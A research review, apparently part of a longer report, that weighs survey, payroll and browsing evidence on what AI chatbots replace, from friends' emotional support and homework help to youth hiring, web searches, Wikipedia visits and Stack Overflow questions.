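Differences in question wording probably explain much of the variation. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22, describes a boy who asked a chatbot how to calm down before an important soccer game. He would count in RAND's survey because he was nervous, but he might not call the help he got emotional support. The British question is the broadest, and regular use was much rarer than the overall figure of 33%, with 8% of respondents using AI in these ways weekly and 4% daily. In Pew's adult survey, 4% of Americans used chatbots for companionship.

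None of these questions shows what AI replaced. RAND also found that 63% of the young users had told nobody that they used chatbots for this, but they may still have talked to someone about the problem itself. For example, a girl might tell her mother about her exam nerves without mentioning that she had already asked ChatGPT about them.

### Whom they would have talked to

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, did mention the alternative to AI in a 2025 survey question. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that about a third of teenagers who used AI companions had chosen to discuss "important or serious matters with AI companions instead of real people". Since 72% of teenagers had used a companion, that is about a quarter of all teenagers. The question went to 758 users, according to slides by Robb, the organisation's head of research.

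But Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) makes clear that having done it once was enough to count. The word "instead" is also ambiguous, because a boy who told a chatbot about a crush could say yes whether he would otherwise have told his best friend or nobody.

The polling company Verasight came closer to asking what people would do without AI. In September 2025 it asked 353 Americans who had used AI for mental health or emotional support whether they could turn to anyone else about their mental health if they lost access to the chatbot. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports that 53% said they had a strong network of friends and family, 22% said they routinely saw a professional and 17% said they had nobody. The remaining 8% said they didn't use a chatbot for this purpose. The sampling error is almost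 seven points either way, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that most users have somebody they could turn to.

People who have someone to confide in may still not turn to them. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Asked why they chose AI over a person, 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, and 40% said they had no one they trusted to talk to. Respondents could give several reasons, but at least 22% gave the first of these without the second. Many of them might have kept quiet without AI. One participant in Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* didn't want to be "the friend who's always complaining".

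Varadarajan and colleagues recruited participants through a website for online studies, and these participants were much more unwell than typical chatbot users, so the percentages don't apply to users in general. The researchers say their data can't show whether AI displaced other support or filled a gap.

The most useful question is in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It asked who they would "ask or chat with first" about various subjects if they had the choice. The possible answers were a trusted adult, a friend, an AI chatbot, someone else or no one. For feelings or personal problems, 56% chose an adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot, so at most 7% chose no one.

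About 32% of all children, or 37% of those who use AI, have talked to AI about their feelings, far more than that 5%. Even if this group includes every child who chose a chatbot and every child who chose no one, about three in five of the group would still go to a person first. Most of them, then, probably use AI in addition to the people they confide in, or when those people aren't available. The question can't show which, because the words "if given the choice" exclude situations where children have no choice. One of Hopelab's interviewees, for example, turned to a chatbot at four in the morning to ask how to manage stress.

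Young people who use AI for support also differ in how much help they have from others. Fisher's *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* describes a survey of 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 by the Rithm Project, which studies young people's relationships. The 18% who relied on AI for emotional support fell into two groups. Most people in the first group said they always had someone to turn to, compared with only 7% in the second. The first group could easily ask both AI and a friend, while many in the second would probably have kept their problems to themselves without AI. According to another Rithm Project result, cited by Hopelab, nearly half of the teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support turn to them more often than to people. These teenagers may have started talking to people less, or they may never have talked to them much.

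### Homework and questions at work

Children are much more willing to go to AI first with schoolwork than with their feelings. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 23% would ask a chatbot first for help with schoolwork and 58% would ask a trusted adult. At most 19% would ask a friend first, so when AI replaces someone's help with homework, it probably replaces a parent's or teacher's more often than a classmate's. The share who would ask AI first rises from 14% among 9- to 12-year-olds to 38% among 16- and 17-year-olds, perhaps partly because fewer parents can help with the harder work.

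About 73% of all the children had used AI for schoolwork, more than three times the share who would ask it first. Much of this use must therefore replace the child's own effort or add to help from people. Little of it is probably new activity, because the homework is compulsory. Of the children who use AI for homework, only 16% say they have difficulty starting or finishing it without AI.

There is much less evidence about colleagues. Epoch AI's July survey asked workers about tasks they used to hand over, which leaves out quick questions to colleagues. For *Interviewees see AI chatbots as fast, easy, personalized, customizable and friendly*, CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, interviewed weekly chatbot users in the United States and India. One American used Microsoft's Copilot to navigate a confusing website and was glad of the help because they did not want to "admit to a human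 that I couldn't figure it out". An Indian interviewee valued being able to ask a chatbot "irritating" questions that friends and family would not want to hear repeatedly.

The American would probably have struggled on alone, so AI probably didn't replace anyone's help. The Indian interviewee may have asked friends once and the chatbot every time after that. These are only two people, and neither was necessarily talking about work. To measure the effect on colleagues, researchers could survey employees about the last question they asked AI and whether they would otherwise have asked someone, looked it up or left it unanswered.

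### What the helper loses

Suppose three new employees each ask a senior colleague how to claim travel expenses, and each answer takes her five minutes. If they ask a chatbot instead, she saves fifteen minutes. But she doesn't find out that all three misunderstood the same page of the staff handbook, so she doesn't correct the page. She also loses a reason to talk to people she hardly knows, and some practice at explaining the rules. And the next person with the same question can't find the answer in a private chat, as they could on a public forum.

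Teachers have more to lose in this way, because pupils' questions show them what to explain again. In Common Sense Media's survey, 56% of children who find it hard to stay focused on assignments use AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other children. If AI replaces some of the first group's questions in class, teachers will hear less from the pupils whose questions they most need.

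Friends may be relieved when someone takes personal problems to a chatbot instead of to them. One of Hopelab's interviewees had been confiding in a friend about trouble with a partner, but turned to a chatbot after the friend went through a break-up and didn't want to hear about conflicts. Hopelab points to research suggesting that talking through problems with friends can strengthen the friendship, and asks what happens to young people whose friends no longer come to them for support.

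People may also overestimate how much of a burden they are. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologists Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and how good helping would make them feel, and overestimated the inconvenience. The experiments didn't involve mental health crises, where the burden can be real, but they suggest that in ordinary cases, someone who avoids asking a friend for help may be denying the friend a welcome chance to give it.

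AI can also help people connect with their friends. Some of Hopelab's interviewees used it to prepare for a difficult conversation or to word an email to a grieving friend. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people whose chatbot had suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. The suggestion may have prompted them to do so, or chatbots may suggest friends more often to users who mention their friends.

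### Crowding out, or filling a gap

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that AI gradually draws people away from each other. They say this often starts by accident. For example, a worker asks AI for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is addressed to and gets a sympathetic reply. The worker starts to see AI as a good listener and goes back to it with the next problem. Friends, who are sometimes busy or asleep, start to seem worse by comparison. One of Hopelab's interviewees noticed something similar, becoming irritated when friends didn't reply quickly.

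Shi and colleagues' main evidence is a trial in which a month of daily personal conversations with ChatGPT made people less inclined to prefer a human for such conversations. They acknowledge that stated preferences may not match what people do.

The opposing view is that people turn to AI because they are already lonely. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 14% of children who often feel lonely would take their feelings to a chatbot first, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never do. Among AI users who find it hard to make friends, 48% have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who don't find it hard at all. But these differences could also arise if AI were making children lonelier, and Common Sense Media says its data can't settle the matter. Its future surveys will cover new groups of children, so they won't show whether the same child becomes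 lonelier after starting to use AI.

A survey of 1,090 people in China fits neither view neatly. In *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted respondents into five groups by the kinds of support they got from AI. The group that relied on AI most for emotional support and companionship reported the least support from people, averaging 1.76, compared with 3.58 in the group that got least from AI. This is consistent with the idea that people use AI because they lack help, but the same group also scored lowest on needing and seeking support, which would be odd if they had turned to AI because they couldn't get enough elsewhere. They may have withdrawn from others, before or after they started using AI. The five groups rank in the same order on all four measures of real-life support and well-being, so the results may also partly reflect how people fill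 in rating scales.

A lack of support doesn't fully explain who confides in AI. In the Rithm Project's survey, about 20% of young people had weaker connections to others but used AI only for information and tasks. In total, about as many relied on it for emotional support.

In Pew's February survey, 72% of adults who use chatbots said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships with other people, 13% said they helped and 15% said they hurt. Users may not notice a friendship fading, and Pew didn't survey their friends.

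The surveys give good reason to think that lonely people are more drawn to AI, but only weak evidence that AI made them lonely. Daily emotional use is at 4% in the UK, so if AI is displacing contact with other people, it is probably doing so mainly among a small group of heavy users, for whom the effect could still be serious. Loneliness could also be both a cause and an effect of AI use. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that people who keep taking their troubles to AI because they fear burdening their friends get fewer chances to discover that those friends would have responded with care.

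## Surveys of firms and employment records

AI's effect on paid work is easier to track than its effect on help from friends, because no official statistic records when someone takes a problem to a chatbot instead of a friend. Firms can report in surveys what they use AI for and whether they employ fewer people because of it, and payroll and tax records show how many people they actually employ.

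### What American firms say AI does

The US Census Bureau added questions about AI to its regular business survey from November 2025 to early 2026, and about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly a tenth of those it contacted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. For example, if nine firms have 10 employees each, another has 110, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 55% of employees work at a firm that does. The weighted figure counts all 110 employees at that firm, even if only three of them use AI.

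Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer functions. The most common functions are sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). A small firm that now writes its advertisements with AI may have dropped an agency, saved its owner time or started advertising for the first time.

The survey also asked how AI had affected workers' tasks. Among firms that use AI, 91% said it supported people in tasks they still do, and 66% said it did only that. AI can therefore have replaced tasks in at most 34% of these firms, and the same limit applies to creating new tasks. Of the firms where AI had replaced tasks, 71% said it had replaced only a small number, so AI has replaced more than a few tasks in at most about one in ten AI-using firms. Only 2% of firms reported a decrease in employment because of AI.

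These answers probably miss some paid work that AI replaced. In Epoch AI's July survey, one worker in five said AI had largely taken over a task that they or their team used to delegate. If an office manager makes her own charts with a chatbot and stops paying a freelancer for them, her firm can truthfully say that AI supports her work and that its headcount hasn't changed. The business survey covers only businesses with employees, so it wouldn't ask the freelancer about the lost work.

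According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms were more likely to report staff cuts if they used AI in more functions and had invested more in operating it. After allowing for both, there was no significant link between cuts and how widely workers used AI in their own tasks. This may be because a firm needs fewer people when it reorganises its customer service around AI, but not when an employee drafts emails with a chatbot. Some firms may also have decided to cut staff first, which gave them a reason to buy AI. Firms with broader AI use also tended to do better commercially, so the cuts don't seem to come mainly from firms in trouble.

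### Why estimates of adoption run from 18% to 78%

Other surveys from the same months give much higher adoption rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three of them. The table adds the Census Bureau's weighted figure.

| Survey, late 2025 | Who answered | What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's business survey | Firms | Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
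| The same survey, weighted by employment | Firms | Employees whose firm does so | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Employees whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Employees whose firm uses any kind of AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the biggest reason for the differences is whom each survey samples and what it counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. A survey that counts each firm once therefore mostly describes small businesses.

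Firm size can't explain most of the range, though. Weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's figure by 14 points, but it is still 46 points below the executives' 78%. Some of the remaining gap comes from what counts as AI, since the executives' figure falls to 54% when only large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are counted.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and then it began asking about any business function. After the change, reported use in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling. Allen suggests that firms may still take the question to mean substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report using AI. About one firm in ten told the Census Bureau that it didn't know.

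None of these rates can show how much work AI replaces, because a firm counts as an adopter whether one employee polishes emails with AI or AI answers all its customers' calls. People also use AI much less intensively than the higher figures suggest. In the survey of individuals, 41% used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

### What executives report and expect

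Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, including the Americans whose answers produced the 78% figure. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their own firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee.

They expected AI to do more over the next three years, on average raising productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cutting employment by 0.7%. Employment would fall because output wouldn't grow as fast as productivity, as with the tax office that needed more clients to keep all its preparers busy. Yotzov and colleagues put the expected loss at about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees, who answered the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

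Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 corporate executives, who on the whole expected small declines in employment. Larger companies were more inclined to cut routine clerical jobs, while smaller companies were more inclined to add technical ones.

European surveys seem to disagree about how AI affects employment, but their results can both be right. Genre and Parpais report that, in an early 2026 Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Banque de France (2026) describes a euro area survey in which manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. For example, a firm with a full order book might buy AI and hire ten people when it would otherwise have hired twelve, so it would be growing even though AI had reduced its hiring. Measuring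 that reduction requires asking firms what they would have done without AI, as well as whether they expect to grow.

### Work that customers take back

Suppose a tax preparation office uses no AI, but a fifth of its callers start asking chatbots their questions instead, and the office lays off one preparer. If the Census Bureau asks whether the office uses AI, the owner says no. If it asks whether AI has reduced employment there, she may say no again, because she noticed only that fewer people called. If she later closes the office, it drops out of the survey.

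Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are likely to be well informed about their own firms. That is reasonable for software an executive has bought, but executives may not know why customers left, since customers rarely say. Firm surveys are therefore least informative when work moves from paid workers to consumers, as Frey describes. Payroll records would show the lost jobs whatever the cause, but to attribute them to AI, researchers need a comparison group that AI affected less.

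### Growing firms and shrinking occupations

Firms that use AI can also grow while the occupation whose work AI does shrinks. Suppose two insurance companies of equal size each employ 40 claims clerks and 60 other people. One adopts AI that halves the clerks' work on each policy, lowers its prices and wins half of its rival's customers. With 50% more business, it needs 30 clerks and 90 other staff, so its workforce grows from 100 to 120. The rival, with half its former business, keeps 20 clerks and 30 others, so the two companies together now employ 50 clerks, down from 80.

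Together, the two companies now employ 50 clerks instead of 80, and the same 120 other people as before. AI replaced 30 clerks, and most of those jobs disappeared at the company that never used it. A survey of firms that use AI would show a 20% rise in employment. A comparison between the two companies would make AI look even better for jobs, since the company without it lost half its staff.

Researchers therefore have to follow occupations and firms at the same time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI across occupations and firms from 2010 to 2023. In their model, a labour-saving technology can affect workers' productivity directly and indirectly.

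An occupation can also grow after AI takes over some of its tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago people should stop training radiologists. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, but the US is short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories, judge how urgent a case is and sign off on reports. The population has also aged and needs more scans, so the shortage doesn't show that AI created work for radiologists.

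### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

Denmark has unusually good data for testing whether AI use affects pay and employment. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, office clerks and software developers.

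They compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that hadn't. They measured how much each group changed after chatbots arrived, then subtracted the non-adopters' change from the adopters' change, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if employment fell from 100 to 97 at adopting workplaces and from 100 to 96 at the others, the estimated effect would be a gain of one.

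The estimated effects on earnings and hours two years after ChatGPT's launch were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily chatbot users and for people who reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't cut jobs or hire fewer young people than other workplaces.

Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. About 17% of users at workplaces with an employer initiative had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. Examples included checking AI output and writing rules for its use, tasks that exist only because of AI.

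Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to IT support or clerical work, where formal qualifications matter less. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed workers. This would follow from Autor's argument if AI gives people expertise they lack, but people about to change careers may also be keener to try new tools.

The main reason to doubt the zero result is that AI also affected the comparison group. About 40% of workers had used chatbots for work even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, and employer initiatives only about doubled that share, so the study compares more AI use with less. The method also can't detect an effect that both groups share. For example, if clients of every accounting firm start asking chatbots at home, firms with and without chatbots lose the same amount of work, and the estimated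 effect is zero. The records also end in December 2024, and AI has become much more capable since then.

### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI may have reduced employment comes from American payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and followed each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026.

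Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (an index of 89 compared with 110). The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment at all ages rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% overall, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

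Part of the 19% gap may come from young people taking less exposed jobs rather than being out of work. Suppose exposed and less exposed jobs each employ 100 young people, and ten graduates who would have become programmers become nurses instead. Employment is then 90 in one group and 110 in the other, a gap of 18%, although everyone has a job. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between more and less exposed occupations, but that measure doesn't count graduates who choose a different first job.

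The gap comes from slower hiring. Young people in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large as for those in the least exposed. Slower hiring may help explain why so few firms report cuts. A manager who doesn't replace a departing junior analyst may not think of that as AI reducing employment, especially if sales were also slow that year.

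Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic on how people use Claude. Youth employment fell most in occupations where Claude mainly does the task itself, and was flat or rising where it mainly helps people do the task. AI explains this pattern better than a general slowdown does. But conversation records rarely show the user's job, so when a landscaper has Claude build an app, the conversation counts as automation of software development. An occupation could therefore score high on automation because firms use AI in place of junior staff, or because people who used to buy the service now use AI to do the work themselves.

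The main rival explanation is that the job market has worsened for graduates in general, and exposed occupations employ more of them. Employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of workers with a degree in each occupation halves that difference to 9 points. Also allowing for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. However, AI may be especially good at what people learn in college, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise both possibilities but can't tell from their data which is right.

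Remote work is another possible cause. In *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, Dobson (2026) reports research suggesting that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people. But in the payroll data, accounting for remote work alone reduces the difference only from 18 points to 15, so remote work can't be the main cause there.

There are two other reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, although the gap had roughly returned to its earlier level by November 2022. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as an estimate of what AI caused, which seems right. AI plausibly caused some of the decline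 in hiring, anywhere from a small share to most of it.

### Canada and France

Canadian evidence also points to hiring more than to job losses. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada, compares other jobs with those that are more exposed to AI and less likely to be complemented by it. Employment generally grew in both groups between November 2022 and December 2025. Some trends began before AI was widely available, and others could reflect the recovery from the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States.

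Researchers at the Bank of Canada looked instead at how easily unemployed people find work, comparing occupations with high and low exposure to AI. The gap in job-finding rates was 13.9 percentage points in 2025, according to The Logic, compared with 2.2 points between 2015 and 2019. The rates at which people lost or left jobs were almost the same. Employment can still grow, because people who already have jobs keep them. But the earlier figure is from before the pandemic, so some of the change may have happened before ChatGPT was released.

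A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). A weak economy can also reduce youth hiring, since people entering the job market depend most on new openings.

The evidence from France is less definite. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French treasury (DG Trésor), studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because they cover too short a period and firms still make only modest use of AI. The paper notes an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers, which could be linked to AI. As in the United States, other causes could produce a similar slowdown. Employers' explanations may not help much, because, according to DG Trésor, firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other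 reasons.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young workers had declined in occupations exposed to AI, much as in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for the decline. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt chatbots and then stop hiring juniors. AI may not be the cause, or firms may be hiring less because of what they expect AI to do later. A third possibility is that customers are doing more of the work themselves, which would reduce hiring at firms with and without chatbots. If so, payroll records should show that youth hiring fell most in occupations that sell simple services directly to the public, such as tax preparation, and less in those that mainly serve their own employer.

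## What shrank: web browsing, question forums and freelance work

If people use AI in place of web searches, forum questions and freelancers, records should show a decline in all three. But these also rise and fall for other reasons, so a drop after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 proves little by itself. A better test is whether the drop was largest where AI is most useful.

The estimated effect of AI on Wikipedia's traffic depends heavily on the comparison used. Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the usual links, by default in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) therefore compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions. The average English article received 4,222 visits a month from search engines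 before May 2024 and 3,559 over the rest of the year, a fall of 16%. But visits to the German versions also fell, by 11%, without AI Overviews. If the English articles had followed the German trend, they would have received about 3,764 visits a month, and the actual figure is about 5% below that. A comparison with French articles gives almost the same result.

Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers account for the whole difference, their visits from search engines fell by roughly 12% to 14%. These readers mostly read a shorter text instead, and no paid expert lost work, because volunteers write Wikipedia.

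Chatbots themselves seem to have had less effect on Wikipedia at first. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) reports that page views rose in five of six languages after ChatGPT's release, but they also rose in languages of countries where ChatGPT was unavailable. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence by comparing articles with each other. Articles similar to what ChatGPT writes lost views relative to less similar ones. More recently, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views fell by roughly 8% in 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. The foundation blamed both generative AI and social media.

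### Questions to strangers

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions without pay. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared it with forums where ChatGPT should have mattered less: its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was worse at. Activity on Stack Overflow fell relative to both. The results also suggest that chatbots are better substitutes for the forum in programming languages with more training data, which a general loss of interest in forums wouldn't explain.

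*Beyond Code* (2025) reports that the economists Burtch, Lee and Chen also found that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, but not on the general discussion site Reddit. This makes sense if people go to Stack Overflow for solutions, such as a fix for a broken line of code, which a chatbot can provide, and to Reddit partly for company. For example, a chatbot can't tell a new father how other new fathers are coping.

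*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports that answers fell 22%, from 543,533 before ChatGPT's release to 425,391 after. The count has no comparison group, so the drop includes any decline that would have happened without ChatGPT.

A programmer who asks AI instead of posting a question is replacing informal help from other people, while one who asks AI instead of reading an old answer is replacing their own effort. Reading is probably far more common than posting, because anyone can read an answer on a public forum. Fewer new posts also mean fewer answers to look up later. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts received about the same votes as before, so the missing posts weren't just duplicates or poor questions.

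### Fewer web searches

Searching the web is the most obvious way to find something out alone. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, 2025) tracked activity on the computers of 2,041 US users who started using a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted someone as an adopter after three consecutive weeks of use, and compared adopters with people who started later.

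For about five months, the adopters searched roughly as much as before. Their searches then fell by 21.7%, according to UCLA Anderson Review, or about seven a week from an average of 33. Searches worded as questions fell, but searches for the name of a website, such as "reddit", did not. People seem to have kept using search engines to get to particular websites but started asking their questions elsewhere.

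A later study, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), found a larger fall. It followed 1,008 US households that started using ChatGPT between late 2024 and mid-2025. In the first four weeks, they made about nine more searches a week than expected from the comparison group. Twenty to thirty weeks after starting, they made about 14 fewer, a drop of 39%. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) also found a short-lived rise, which suggests that chatbots can add to searching as well as replace it.

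The early rise is also a reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the later fall, because people choose when to start using a chatbot. Someone looking for a flat may start using ChatGPT and search the web more in the same week. Once they find a flat, they will search less, with or without ChatGPT.

Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a change OpenAI made on 5 February 2025, when it extended ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Previously, only people with accounts could use it. The study compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that used Google's Gemini instead. On average, the change had no detectable effect on how often the ChatGPT households used ordinary search engines, although the margin of error is almost four searches a week either way. Among households that had searched less than about 18 times a week, searches fell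 by 3.7 a week, or 36%.

That second result is hard to interpret because ChatGPT use in the same households rose by only about one session every nine weeks. Most of the fall in searches would therefore have to come from conversations people were already having with ChatGPT, which could now include current prices or news. That is possible, but a drop of nearly four searches a week seems large for such a change. The test also measures only the effect of adding web search to ChatGPT, so it doesn't contradict a larger effect from starting to use a chatbot.

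Newer traffic figures show how common AI answers have become, but not what they replaced. Shi and colleagues cite a November 2026 statement by OpenAI that people now search with ChatGPT a fifth as often as with Google, not counting requests that ChatGPT answers without searching the web. People may ask ChatGPT things they would never have typed into a search engine, so Google has not necessarily lost a fifth of its searches. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to another website, but some of those were searches that don't need a click, such as checking the weather.

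### Websites that lose their readers

When people use a chatbot instead of searching the web, websites can lose visitors. Shi and colleagues found that only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. In Padilla and colleagues' data, traffic from chatbot adopters did not fall significantly at the 500 most visited websites, but it fell by 41.8% at the millions of small sites that together make up the bottom quarter of all traffic.

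AI can reduce paid work even when it replaces people's own effort. Suppose a woman asks AI which bicycle lock to buy instead of reading three reviews on websites that pay their writers from advertising. She saves twenty minutes of reading, but each site loses a little income, and if enough readers do the same, a writer loses a job. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff, though AI was probably not the only cause. A survey that asked the woman what she would have done without AI would miss this effect, because it would record only that she'd have looked it up.

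### What households did with the time

People who find answers faster can stop sooner, ask more questions or do something else. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied which of these happens, using browsing records from the home computers of over 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. A language model sorted the 160,000 most visited websites by purpose. It classed Google, Amazon and school platforms as productive, Facebook and Twitch as leisure, and YouTube as mixed.

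The main analysis compares browsing in 2024 with browsing in 2022 for 42,886 households. In a simple comparison, households that had tried ChatGPT increased their productive browsing by 71% more, and their leisure browsing by 48% more, than similar households. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the difference, because a man who loses his job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend all day on job sites because he is out of work.

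To get around this, Blank and colleagues used an instrument, something that makes a household more likely to adopt ChatGPT but, they assume, doesn't otherwise affect its later browsing. Their instrument was the share of a household's 2021 browsing time spent on websites whose main activities ChatGPT could mostly do. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet score high for this overlap with ChatGPT, and Netflix scores low. They compared households with similar incomes and ages in the same metropolitan area, and adjusted for the broad topics each household browsed.

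The method amounts to a division. Households whose 2021 habits were one standard deviation more exposed were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and their leisure browsing grew by about 4% more. For every 100 such households, then, the habits produced 2.5 extra adopters. The method attributes all the extra leisure to those 2.5, so each of them needs a very large increase to raise the average for all 100. The estimate is 151 log points. A log point is a hundredth of a unit on the natural logarithm scale, so

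e^1.51 ≈ 4.5

and leisure browsing rises to about four and a half times its previous level. Productive browsing time stayed the same, with an estimated increase of 1%. The share of browsing spent on search fell by 18 percentage points and the share spent on news by 4, while games gained 10. Part of the fall in those shares simply reflects the growth in leisure.

Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT makes productive tasks faster and that people spend the saved time on leisure. In the half-hours around ChatGPT use, 80% of browsing was on productive sites, including sites for coursework, writing and job applications. ChatGPT users also spent more of those half-hours on Google than similar people who never used ChatGPT, so they often use the two together.

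To estimate efficiency gains from browsing time, the researchers needed to know how people normally divide extra time online. They measured this using rain, which keeps people indoors. When total browsing rises by 10%, productive browsing rises by about 9% and leisure browsing by about 14%. On that pattern, a 151-point rise in leisure browsing should come with a 102-point rise in productive browsing, but the actual rise was 1 point. The researchers assume that the 101-point gap arose because people got more done in the same time. This gives an efficiency gain of 176%, or 76% if ChatGPT also made leisure somewhat more efficient. Less favourable assumptions reduce the gain to 1%.

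### How far to trust the household estimates

Even the range of 76% to 176% doesn't mean what it seems to. Blank and colleagues call these "scaled" gains, and their model defines them by

1 + scaled gain = (1 + actual gain)^(1 − η)

where η describes how slowly productive tasks lose their value as a household does more of them. At the researchers' preferred setting, η is about 0.84. A scaled gain of 76% then means that people get about 30 times as much done per hour, and a scaled gain of 176% means about 500 times as much. That might be true of a single question about a dripping tap, but it can't be true on average of everything from shopping to job hunting. Either the leisure estimate is too high or the model doesn't fit.

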